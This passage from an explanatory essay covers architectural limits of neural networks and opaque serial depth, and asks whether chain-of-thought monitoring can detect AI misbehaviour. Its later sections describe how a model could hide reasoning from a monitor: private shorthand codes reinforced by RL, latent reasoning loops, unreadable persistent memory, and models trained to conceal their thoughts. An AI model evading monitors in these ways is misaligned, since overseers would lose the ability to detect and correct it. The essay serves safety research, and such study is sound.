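However, the theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, with every example counting equally regardless of order. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, usually without the pretraining text. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset, which the researchers list as its main limitation. Their experiments therefore matter more than the theorem.

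In one set of experiments, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved a snapshot after each third of the training. They then trained earlier snapshots on text generated by later ones, and later snapshots on text generated by earlier ones. Training loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, by 0.1% to 30%, when the later snapshot trained on the earlier one's text. This fits the idea that models return to their starting point more easily than they leave it. But the two directions used different texts, and the earlier snapshots may have produced text that was easier to predict.

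In the other experiments, Ji and colleagues looked for a rebound. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones, and ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but their scores fell faster under unsafe training and ended up lower. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models were back near their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was faster in a 7-billion-parameter model than in smaller ones from the same family, and faster in models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) than in those pretrained on 2 trillion.

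Training on unsafe answers should make a model less safe, so the better evidence for elasticity is that more safe training led to a worse result. A learner that just accumulated evidence would need more unsafe examples to undo the extra safe training. However, all the models were small by current standards, and cost kept the researchers from checking the effect throughout pretraining and alignment. They suggest cleaning the pretraining data as one remedy, though it would be expensive. If they are right, a safety bias added at the end of training is the bias most likely to wash out, and scaling up would make it more fragile.

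### Writing a prior into the starting weights

Developers can choose a network's starting bias instead of relying on the one that random weights provide. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) put a chosen prior into a network's starting weights, which makes it possible to observe how training affects that prior.

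They began with a Bayesian model that favours artificial languages with short descriptions, such as the set of all strings that repeat AB one or more times. They drew many languages from the model's prior and used them for meta-learning, which trains a network to learn well. In each round, they copied the network, trained the copy on a sample from one language, and tested it on further strings from that language. They then adjusted the original's weights so that the next copy would learn such a language better. This process changed the network's starting weights but not its architecture.

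When tested on 56 new artificial languages, the network needed almost as few examples as the Bayesian model. The same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many.

McCoy and Griffiths then trained both networks on 8.5 million words of English that parents said to their children. They scored each network by perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, where lower is better. A model that always gave 20 words an equal chance would score 20.

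| Size of hidden layer | Share of the English data | Random start | Start with the chosen prior | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 11% |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 3% |
| 1,024 | All | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.4% |

For the large network, doubling the data removed most of the benefit. But large networks with very little data also gained hardly anything. McCoy and Griffiths suggest that these networks first need enough English to adapt weights tuned to languages with at most ten symbols.

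The prior had almost no remaining effect on average performance, but it still affected the kinds of sentence it had been designed for. The artificial languages often repeated a unit many times, much as English does in phrases like "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". After training on all the English data, the network with the chosen prior usually handled such deep repetition better than the other network. It also showed more priming, meaning that seeing a sentence once made it more likely to predict the same sentence again. Most ordinary text contains few deeply nested phrases, so the difference barely affects an average over such text. Similarly, a safety bias could persist or disappear in rare situations without visibly changing the score on a general benchmark.

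It is less clear that the network received a prior. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this kind of training gives a network mechanisms, such as a way of counting, that it reuses on later tasks. Meta-training on a single artificial language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, if the right mechanism was useful for learning that language. If so, the bias may have lasted because the mechanisms remained useful for English, so the data didn't push the network to discard them. A disposition that later training doesn't use might not last.

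### Starting weights against architecture

In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked which of the two matters more. They meta-trained 430 models of four types: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers, and LSTMs, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory.

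In one test, the networks had to learn a rule such as "red and not striped" from five examples. With images as input and random starting weights, the four types scored between 64% and 72% after 200 training steps. With meta-trained weights, they scored between 82% and 86% after a single step. In another test, the networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. Meta-trained weights raised the transformer's accuracy from 12% to 90%, well above the 74% that a convolutional network reached from random weights, but raised the LSTM's only from 8% to 26%. Good starting weights therefore made up for the architecture in some cases but not in others.

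The advantage disappeared on tasks that were very different from those in meta-training. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained networks to infer remainder functions, which give the remainder when a number is divided by a fixed divisor. The divisors ran from 1 to 20 in meta-training and from 21 to 40 in the test. On familiar divisors, the average squared error was below 0.3 for every type of network. On the new ones it was above 50, and every meta-trained network did worse than the same type of network with random weights and ten training steps. When the number of data points increased from 20 to 100, the error of a meta-trained LSTM that received the numbers in binary rose from 99 to 113, while the error of its randomly initialised counterpart fell from 46 to 22. In one example the researchers plotted, the meta-trained LSTM produced curves that resembled those for the old divisors even though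 the data clearly indicated a new one.

The comparison doesn't show that the prior would persist through longer training, because the meta-trained networks had only one training step to adapt, and further steps might well have corrected them. It does show that a bias can be very helpful on tasks similar to the ones that produced it and harmful on less similar tasks.

The character test also suggests that architecture matters most when the training examples are less representative of the test. When Bencomo and colleagues restricted meta-training to ancient alphabets and then tested the networks on other scripts, the transformer's accuracy fell from 90% to 55%, while the convolutional network's fell only from 95% to 90%. The transformer had to learn the general structure of images from these less representative examples, whereas part of that structure is built into the convolutional network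 and doesn't depend on the training alphabets.

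## Which limits of an architecture are really hard?

People say that a network "can't" do something for three different reasons, and only two of them are hard limits. The difference matters for anyone who wants to put a safety property in the architecture, which looks promising because training can't erase the structure built into a convolutional network.

A network may fail at a task because it can't represent the behaviour, meaning no setting of its weights produces it. The answer may also take more sequential steps than the network can perform before it has to respond. Or suitable weights may exist, but training doesn't find them. This last failure isn't a hard limit, since more data, a different training method or even a rewording of the task might remove it.

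One working set of weights refutes a claimed hard limit, even if nobody knows how to train a network to reach it. No number of failed training runs can show that such weights don't exist, so establishing a hard limit takes a proof, which holds only under its assumptions.

### A symmetry that training can't break

A network is equivariant to a transformation, such as a rotation, if transforming its input always transforms its output in the same way. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), where f is the network, x the input and g the transformation.

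Take a network that predicts where a ball will be in one second. If the ball is at (1, 0) and moves by (0, 1) each second, the right answer is (1, 1). Now rotate the scene anticlockwise by 90 degrees. The ball is at (0, 1) and moves by (−1, 0), so the right answer is (−1, 1), which is the old answer after the same rotation. A designer can guarantee this for every angle by allowing only predictions of the form

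next position = a × position + b × velocity

where a and b are learned numbers. Position and velocity both turn with the scene, so their weighted sum does too, whatever a and b are.

Suppose a steady wind also pushes every ball one unit to the east. No values of a and b can reproduce this, because the push doesn't turn when the scene does. Like Learner B with its ceiling of 0.5, the network will converge on the closest rule it can represent, even after a million observations. But if the designer supplies the wind's direction as a third input that rotates with the others, the network can learn how much weight to give it without breaking the symmetry. The limit on what a network can represent therefore depends on what it receives as input.

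### Does the symmetry still help when data are plentiful?

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing a standard transformer with one that has symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts in position built in. They used 400,000 simulated scenes, each with three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. Each network receives the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, and has to predict their positions at the next. The physics is the same in every orientation, provided that the direction of gravity rotates with the scene.

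In one experiment, the researchers held the amount of computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the equivariant transformer did much better than the standard one. They then trained the standard transformer with data augmentation, applying a new random rotation, reflection or shift each time a scene came up. Augmentation closed the gap when training went through the same scenes thousands of times. The standard network could still represent rules that violate the symmetry, but its training data never supported them.

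Augmentation didn't give the standard transformer the equivariant transformer's saving in computation. When every training example was new, adding altered copies made no difference, and the equivariant transformer's error was about half the standard one's at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. In the fitted curves, the standard transformer's error is about 2.3 times the equivariant one's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest, but the curves are too uncertain to establish that the advantage shrinks as the budget grows.

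The experiment covers one physics problem, and its largest compute budget was about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used. Brehmer and colleagues also measured compute in idealised operations, and two of their models with the same count could differ almost tenfold in training time. The standard transformer had hard limits too. Both networks treated the parts of a scene as an unordered set and had to move each object as a rigid whole. In preliminary tests, enforcing rigidity improved performance substantially, so a limit that matches the problem can be worth keeping.

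A designer who is unsure whether the data have a symmetry can make it a preference rather than a strict requirement. Residual pathway priors, the method behind the molecule results of Finzi and colleagues, do this. In the ball example, the designer would add an unrestricted term to the prediction and penalise its size. According to Wilson, such a network comes close to perfect symmetry with very little training data if the data are symmetric. If there is a wind, the unrestricted term can grow to account for it.

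Designers can also drop the constraint entirely. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had rotation and translation symmetry built into the part that places atoms in space. No amount of training could have removed that symmetry, but the developers left it out when they designed AlphaFold 3. Brehmer and colleagues report that the developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and chose data augmentation instead. They dropped the constraint even though the molecules themselves have this symmetry and building it in excluded nothing the developers wanted.

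### Limits with gaps

Some hard limits are less complete than their designers intended. The shared weights of a convolutional network, for example, don't quite guarantee that shifting the image only shifts the response. One reason is that designers often surround an image with zeros so that the network can process the pixels at the edge. If a filter adds every pixel to its two neighbours, a row of five pixels that each have the value 1 becomes 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, because the outer pixels have a zero on one side. Applying the filter again gives 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. The values now depend on the distance from the edge, even though the original pixels were identical, so training can make the network respond to absolute position.

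Another exception occurs when a network shrinks an image by keeping every second value. If a row reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, keeping every second value from the start leaves 0, 0, 0. Shift the row by one pixel, and the same operation leaves 1, 1, 1. Engineers call this distortion aliasing. Wilson cites a 2023 finding by Gruver and colleagues that, because of aliasing, vision transformers can learn to be more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks are, even though the transformers don't have the constraint built in.

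A limit proved for an idealised network may not hold for a real one, which rounds its numbers. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent network, which updates a running memory with each token, as an LSTM does. In 2025, Grazzi and colleagues proved that, in exact arithmetic, one version of it can't tell whether a row of identical symbols has an odd or even length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample that relies on rounding. In exact arithmetic, repeating the update in the counterexample would change nothing after the first time. If the network rounds every product to two decimal places, its memory alternates between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16) with each new symbol, and so records whether the number of symbols is odd or even.

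The researchers developed this construction with the help of two AI systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They also found that networks of the supposedly limited type learned to solve related counting problems, though not necessarily by the same method. The solutions that people and training algorithms find don't always satisfy a proof's assumptions.

### How many steps can a transformer take?

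The limits that matter most to the debate on hidden reasoning concern computation. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. A layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another in sequence. A longer input adds parallel work but hardly any sequential steps.

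*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that self-attention can't model certain repeating patterns or nested structures unless the number of layers or attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) grows with the length of the input. A standard test case is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any one symbol changes the answer. Hahn showed that on tasks like this, a transformer's decisions become less confident as the string gets longer, until they are barely better than a guess.

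Chiang and Cholak (2022) showed in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* that this isn't a limit on representation, by building a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. They also kept its confidence high with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the values inside the network. The lemma about confidence was correct, but it didn't rule out a transformer that gives the right answers.

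Later proofs compare transformers to circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. If the number of layers is fixed and the precision of the numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Some of the gates may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. If the precision is also fixed, the transformer is weaker still.

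### Five cups and n swaps

A ball is under one of five cups in a row. Someone swaps two cups at a time, n times in all, and then asks where the ball is. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses almost the same example. The paper shows that the same problem can arise in running computer code, or in following chess pieces when each move lists only its start and end squares.

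Fixed-depth circuits can track the rearrangements of four objects. The rearrangements of five objects combine in a more complex way. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any other task in a class called NC¹ can be converted into tracking five or more objects. NC¹ consists of the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has only two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

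If one transformer with a fixed number of layers could follow five cups through any number of swaps without writing anything down, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most researchers believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that no such transformer can do the cups task therefore depends on a conjecture.

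A few more layers are enough to handle much longer sequences, because the network can combine swaps in pairs instead of following them in order. It can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combine the results in pairs. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n swaps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

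The model can instead write down the order after each swap. Suppose the cups start in the order A B C D E. If the first swap exchanges positions 1 and 3, the model writes C B A D E. If the second exchanges positions 3 and 5, it writes C B E D A. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next swap, so every step needs only the same small amount of computation, however long the sequence is.

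| Swaps | Layers that suffice with nothing written down | Orders written if the model records every swap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 8 |
| 64 | 29 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 262,144 | 77 | 262,144 |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer can solve any task in this family, which computer scientists call regular languages, if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the transformer stays within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the length. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that an idealised transformer that can write polynomially many steps solves exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

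Depth and writing can also share the work. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, a 32-layer model can combine 64 rearrangements without writing anything. Writing the order about once every 60 swaps should therefore be enough, and the record of 1,024 swaps would need only about 17 entries. (The introduction to their paper gives 107 as the limit for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80 layers, but these figures leave out the rounding up.)

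Making a transformer wider is a very poor substitute for adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. They tested this by training transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects and recording how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. In networks with 6 to 24 layers, doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers. On the fitted line, a 24-layer network reaches about 310 rearrangements, for which the construction in the proof would use 41 layers. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven rearrangements. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the 24-layer one.

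### Possible but not learned

In these experiments, what the networks learned agreed well with what the theory allows, but often it doesn't. Merrill and colleagues compared three tracking tasks, each with 60 possible states, so that the tasks differed only in how the states combine. One involved rearrangements of five objects, another involved rearrangements of four objects together with a counter from 0 to 4, and the last involved adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 60. A single-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew for both tasks with rearrangements, even though the four-object task with the counter is within TC⁰.

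Merrill and colleagues gave two possible explanations. Transformers might be unable to express some problems in TC⁰, or they might be able to express this one but have trouble learning it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* supports the second explanation by proving that a transformer with an idealised form of attention can express every tracking problem of this easier type. The question remains open for the softmax attention that real models use. The construction uses eight layers for each basic component of a task. The four-object task with the counter has four such components, so it would take 32 layers, and shallower networks might still be unable to do it.

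The same paper introduces StateBench, a benchmark that grades tracking problems by how a computer program would update its variables. In the easiest problems, each variable gets a value once. Then come problems where new values overwrite old ones, where a variable adds to itself, and where variables swap values. Small transformers trained from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 updates learned the two easier kinds at those lengths. On longer sequences, some failed immediately and others kept working up to about ten times the training length. The networks didn't fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths.

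Larger models show a similar pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna did well on the two easier kinds of problem, but their accuracy on the other two fell to chance as inputs grew to 10,000–64,000 tokens. No known theorem requires the failure on variables that add to themselves, and a transformer could in principle also solve the swaps if it wrote out enough steps.

Some failures depended on wording. Small pretrained models got nearly everything right on the easiest problems when the text followed a familiar format, but did little better than chance when the researchers rewrote the same sequences as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet. The two versions are the same mathematical problem, so the difference must come from what the models learned.

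Theories of expressive power are also bad at predicting which patterns transformers can extend to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives the example of two sets of strings, one made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and the other of "ab" and "aabb". The two sets look almost equally hard, but transformers may generalise very differently on them, and earlier theory can't explain why.

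For safety, the distinction means that a failed capability test is weak evidence about a model's limits. If a model fails to plan an attack without writing down its reasoning, the planning may take more sequential steps than the network has. But the same network may also be able to do it with different weights, which later training might produce.

### What do the theorems rule out?

The theorems on fixed depth concern inputs of unlimited length. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that this is a useful abstraction, since a real transformer has a context window that limits its input to perhaps 256,000 tokens. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, an 80-layer network could follow 262,144 swaps in the cups task in a single pass. Describing that many swaps would take more tokens than the window holds, so the theorem rules out no cups problem that fits in such a network's window. The network might still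 fail at the task because training did not find the solution.

The theorems also rule out only exact solutions. They imply that a shallow network must give a wrong answer on some long sequence, but they all allow it to be right nine times out of ten. A developer who wants to prevent a harmful computation needs the network to fail nearly always.

Most importantly, the theorems cover only a network that works alone and answers immediately. A model that can run code could write a ten-line program to track the cups, and the number of layers would no longer matter. If it can save the current order to a file and read it back later, each pass can continue where the last one stopped, even if people can't read the file. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a lasting memory with unreadable contents removes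 any bound on how long a hidden computation can be.

Several models working together can get around the limit. Suppose 64 copies of a 32-layer model each combine 64 swaps into a single rearrangement, and another copy combines their results. Together they can handle 4,096 swaps, which no single copy could do in one pass by this method. One more tier of copies raises the total to 262,144, which would otherwise take a 77-layer network.

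Small changes to the design can remove a limit too. Merrill and colleagues proved that state-space models such as Mamba share the limit on transformers, even though they process text one token at a time. A slightly different version, in which each token can change how the memory updates, can track five cups with a single layer. In Gated DeltaNet, a coefficient controls how strongly each token overwrites the memory. If it can range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the network can express every tracking problem with a finite number of states.

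A hard limit on computation applies only to one network, in one configuration, during one pass over an input of a given length. The configuration includes the number of layers, the precision of the arithmetic and the update rule. A developer can rely on such a limit for safety only if it holds for the whole system people will use, including any notes, programs and other models that system can access.

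## Can a limit on hidden computation keep a model's reasoning readable?

When a task needs more sequential steps than a transformer's layers provide, the transformer has to write down intermediate results, as in the cups task, and people can read them. Many current language models write this kind of text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model, the monitor, can read it and flag signs of planned misbehavior by the first model. The most developed proposal for using a hard limit as a safety property relies on this.

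*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that any sufficiently long chain of sequential reasoning in a transformer must at some point pass through the text the model writes. Inside the model, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. It can return to the bottom layer only through the token the model writes, which becomes input for the next pass. The text therefore serves as the model's working memory.

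Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring can work. A model may have to think out loud because it can't do the task without writing (necessity), or it may tend to do so even when it could manage without (propensity). Training can change the propensity. The argument supports only the necessity, which lasts as long as the architecture stays the same and the task needs more steps than one pass allows.

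Even then, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part could stay hidden. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think many do, such as sabotage that involves planning ahead and avoiding detection, but a system that people trust with high-stakes tasks could do damage without much reasoning.

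### Counting hidden steps

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much a model can do without writing, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead proposed opaque serial depth, the length of the longest step-by-step computation a system can do without passing through a human-readable intermediate result.

To calculate this depth, they rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They mark the points that people can read, usually the tokens, and find the longest path that doesn't pass through one. Strictly, the depth is the length of that path in the circuit where it is shortest, among all circuits that compute the same function. The circuit must also be a reasonable size, because a huge lookup table could reproduce almost any computation in very few steps.

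The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and applies the ReLU (one step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four inputs by their weights at the same time (one step), adds the four products in pairs (two steps) and applies the ReLU (one step), which makes 4.
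- The output unit multiplies four inputs by their weights (one step) and adds the products (two steps), which makes 3.

The total is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because adding eight numbers in pairs takes three steps rather than two. Adding a third hidden layer of four units instead would raise it to 13.

For Google's open Gemma 3 models at the maximum input length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth of 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The true depths may be lower, since a cleverer circuit might do the same work in fewer steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of 1,954 for the smaller model, partly because it lets one operation do the work of several. Figures from different counting methods therefore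 aren't comparable. An upper bound is still useful for safety because it limits how many sequential steps can stay hidden, but it doesn't show how much planning a model could fit into 11,662 elementary operations.

The measure is most informative about design changes. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the network's width and T is the number of tokens. The example has 50 layers and a width of 4,096, and half of its tokens are reasoning steps. The formulas omit constant factors, so the figures show only how depth grows.

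| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | 1,024 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L(log T + log D) | 1,100 | 1,450 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 13,000 | 1.6 million |
| Transformer with continuous latent reasoning | L × reasoning steps × (log T + log D) | 560,000 | 95 million |

In an ordinary transformer, every token ends the hidden path, so a longer text adds only a few steps to the sums inside each layer. A recurrent network carries an unreadable memory from token to token, so each token can extend the path. With continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final internal state straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a word, so one full pass follows another with nothing readable in between.

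Some recurrent designs are shallower than the second row suggests. Sheffield and colleagues explain that Mamba and DeltaNet models normally run token by token, but a parallel calculation gives the same result in far fewer sequential steps. These models are only moderately deeper than a transformer, which fits the earlier proof that Mamba shares the transformer's limit.

### Which points count as readable?

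The calculation depends heavily on which points people mark as readable. If nobody could understand the chain of thought, an ordinary transformer would belong in the last row of the table, and its depth at 131,072 tokens would rise from 1,450 to 95 million without any change to the network.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, which is possible only once the model exists. The other is to look at what training pushed the text to be. Sheffield and colleagues, who did their work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the second approach into a definition. A point in the computation is a natural-language-rooted node if it meets three conditions:

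- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can still produce only symbols whose meanings come from that training. Adding invented symbols, or passing on a list of numbers alongside the words, breaks this condition.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the symbols as a different kind of data.

Gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, must also not flow from later computation back through the node. In ordinary RL, they stop at each token because the model picks tokens by a random draw.

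The third condition prevents developers from disguising hidden computation as readable text. A developer could train one converter to turn a model's internal state into a long block of text, and another to turn the text back into the state. The system would then appear to reason in words, but the text might be an arbitrary code for the state. A limit that only required text between steps would allow this.

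Sheffield and colleagues take the longest path that avoids natural-language-rooted nodes as their version of opaque serial depth. For a standard transformer with width d and input length S, it is roughly

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

For the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum input of 32,768 tokens, this gives 1,976, close to the detailed bound of 1,954.

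A developer can determine this number before training, because it depends only on the architecture, the training plan and how people will run the system. Ordinary post-training doesn't change it, because prompting, RL and distillation (training on another model's outputs) add no new symbols and no new route for hidden information. The number stays the same even if RL turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

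Sheffield and colleagues considered also requiring the text to stay legible, but decided against it because a developer couldn't know in advance whether a model would comply. They also worried that developers would train the text to look like clean English, which might make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. They therefore recommend using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability, not in place of them.

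The measure can also mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears unusually deep because each of its 61 layers runs a long series of adjustments twice, adding 12,200 steps in all. Each series works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it couldn't contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### A hard limit that depends on a soft prior

The architecture forces a model to write out long reasoning, but the model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to write understandable text because pretraining gives them a strong "natural language prior", a tendency to use words as people do. Readability therefore depends on this soft prior as well as a hard limit, since a fixed transformer can't exceed its depth without writing, however it is trained. Further training could weaken the prior and change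 what the writing means.

How long a model's prior preference for plain language lasts depends on what later training rewards. If RL scores only the final answer, and readable and unreadable chains of thought reach the right answer equally often, both earn the same reward. Training then provides no evidence for favoring either, so the preference can last indefinitely.

The odds shift toward unreadable text once it earns even slightly more reward than readable text, perhaps because the developer penalises long chains of thought and a private shorthand is shorter. Suppose a shorthand starts with odds of one in a million and earns 0.1 more reward. By the earlier formula for RL with a penalty for moving away from the base model, its odds would rise only to about seven in a million with β at 20, but to nearly 500 to 1 with a weaker penalty (β at 200).

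In a real training run, the model would also have to produce the shorthand before training could reinforce it, and it is unlikely to produce a complete private code all at once. It is more likely to drop words or use odd abbreviations by chance, and a long run could reinforce these changes one after another.

Developers can also influence the chain of thought unintentionally. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the answer, so training the answer to look good can make the chain look good too. And if developers change the training whenever a monitor detects misbehaviour, they may select for models whose misbehaviour the monitor misses.

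There is little direct evidence about how quickly RL erodes readability. Korbak and colleagues warned that models could drift from legible English as developers scale up RL, but they cited experiments from 2020 and 2022 and didn't measure the effect in current reasoning models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judged that reasoning training had so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining had, and that the text was probably still quite interpretable. They cited stress tests in which models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks they needed a chain of thought to do well. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expected that fine-tuning a model specifically to hide its reasoning would eventually work.

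Another test is to reword the chain of thought, which should destroy a private code but keep the ordinary meaning. Sheffield and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which rewording could moderately reduce performance, for instance by removing words that express doubt. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, where fine-tuning a base model on reworded chains worked about as well as fine-tuning it on the originals. This suggests most of the useful content was in the plain meaning, but it wouldn't rule out a code that a model used only on rare, important occasions.

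Researchers can track the decline more easily by asking a language model to grade the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes grading legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning one would expect). Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of check too weak to certify that a text is interpretable, since coherent text can still leave out what matters.

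The clearest sign of a decline came in September 2026, when OpenAI stated in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording from the model card, "a substantial decrease" compared with previous models. The decline doesn't establish that RL eroded the prior. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and think the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture having contributed significantly.

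### Who can remove the limit?

Although training can't remove a limit on depth, developers can design the next model without it, just as AlphaFold's developers dropped a built-in symmetry. Latent reasoning is the most direct way to do this. Meta's experimental system COCONUT feeds its internal state back into its first layer, so 1,000 reasoning steps would make the computation 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

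Full-bandwidth transformers, which another group proposed in 2026, could be harder to recognise. According to Sheffield and colleagues, such a model can write ordinary words while also passing along an unreadable internal state. A monitor would still see a chain of thought, but long reasoning would no longer have to go through it.

The same reasoning applies to groups of models. Copies that exchange readable text don't increase the opaque depth, even if together they can solve problems that no single copy could, because a monitor can read their messages. But if they exchange internal states instead, they form one long hidden computation.

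Looped transformers are a milder change. They run some of their layers several times before producing each token. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a four-layer network runs its second and third layers three times (1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4), which gives it the same depth as an ordinary eight-layer network. Looping is therefore no worse for monitoring than adding layers, as long as the number of loops stays small. However, Sheffield and colleagues point to a variant in which layers at different depths share stored results from earlier tokens. With this small change, the hidden path can grow with every token and become very long.

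Ordinary scaling increases depth much more slowly. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. Sheffield and colleagues combine this trend with fivefold yearly growth in training compute to estimate that depth would rise about 22% a year. By their count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

Developers have a financial reason to add layers faster. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) argue that leading models have stayed near 100 layers since GPT-3, and that this limits what the models can express. In their experiments, language models kept improving up to 128 layers, and they are already thinking about networks with ten million. They estimate that greater depth made training 1.6 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and project a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. That projection is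 speculative because it extends the trend to a million times as much computation as they measured.

Pretraining gives developers a reason to keep the written chain of thought. Astral Codex Ten points out that models learn to use one partly by reading how people reason, and that nobody can yet train a model to loop internally until it finishes a hard problem. The natural language prior therefore keeps the text readable and makes reasoning in words easier to learn than the alternatives, which discourages developers from removing the limit on hidden computation.

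### The case of DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind has already released a language model, DiffusionGemma, that starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds, instead of writing strictly one token after another. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026), also from Google DeepMind, calculates DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth in two ways. If nobody can read what passes between rounds, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would reduce the larger bound by about two thirds.

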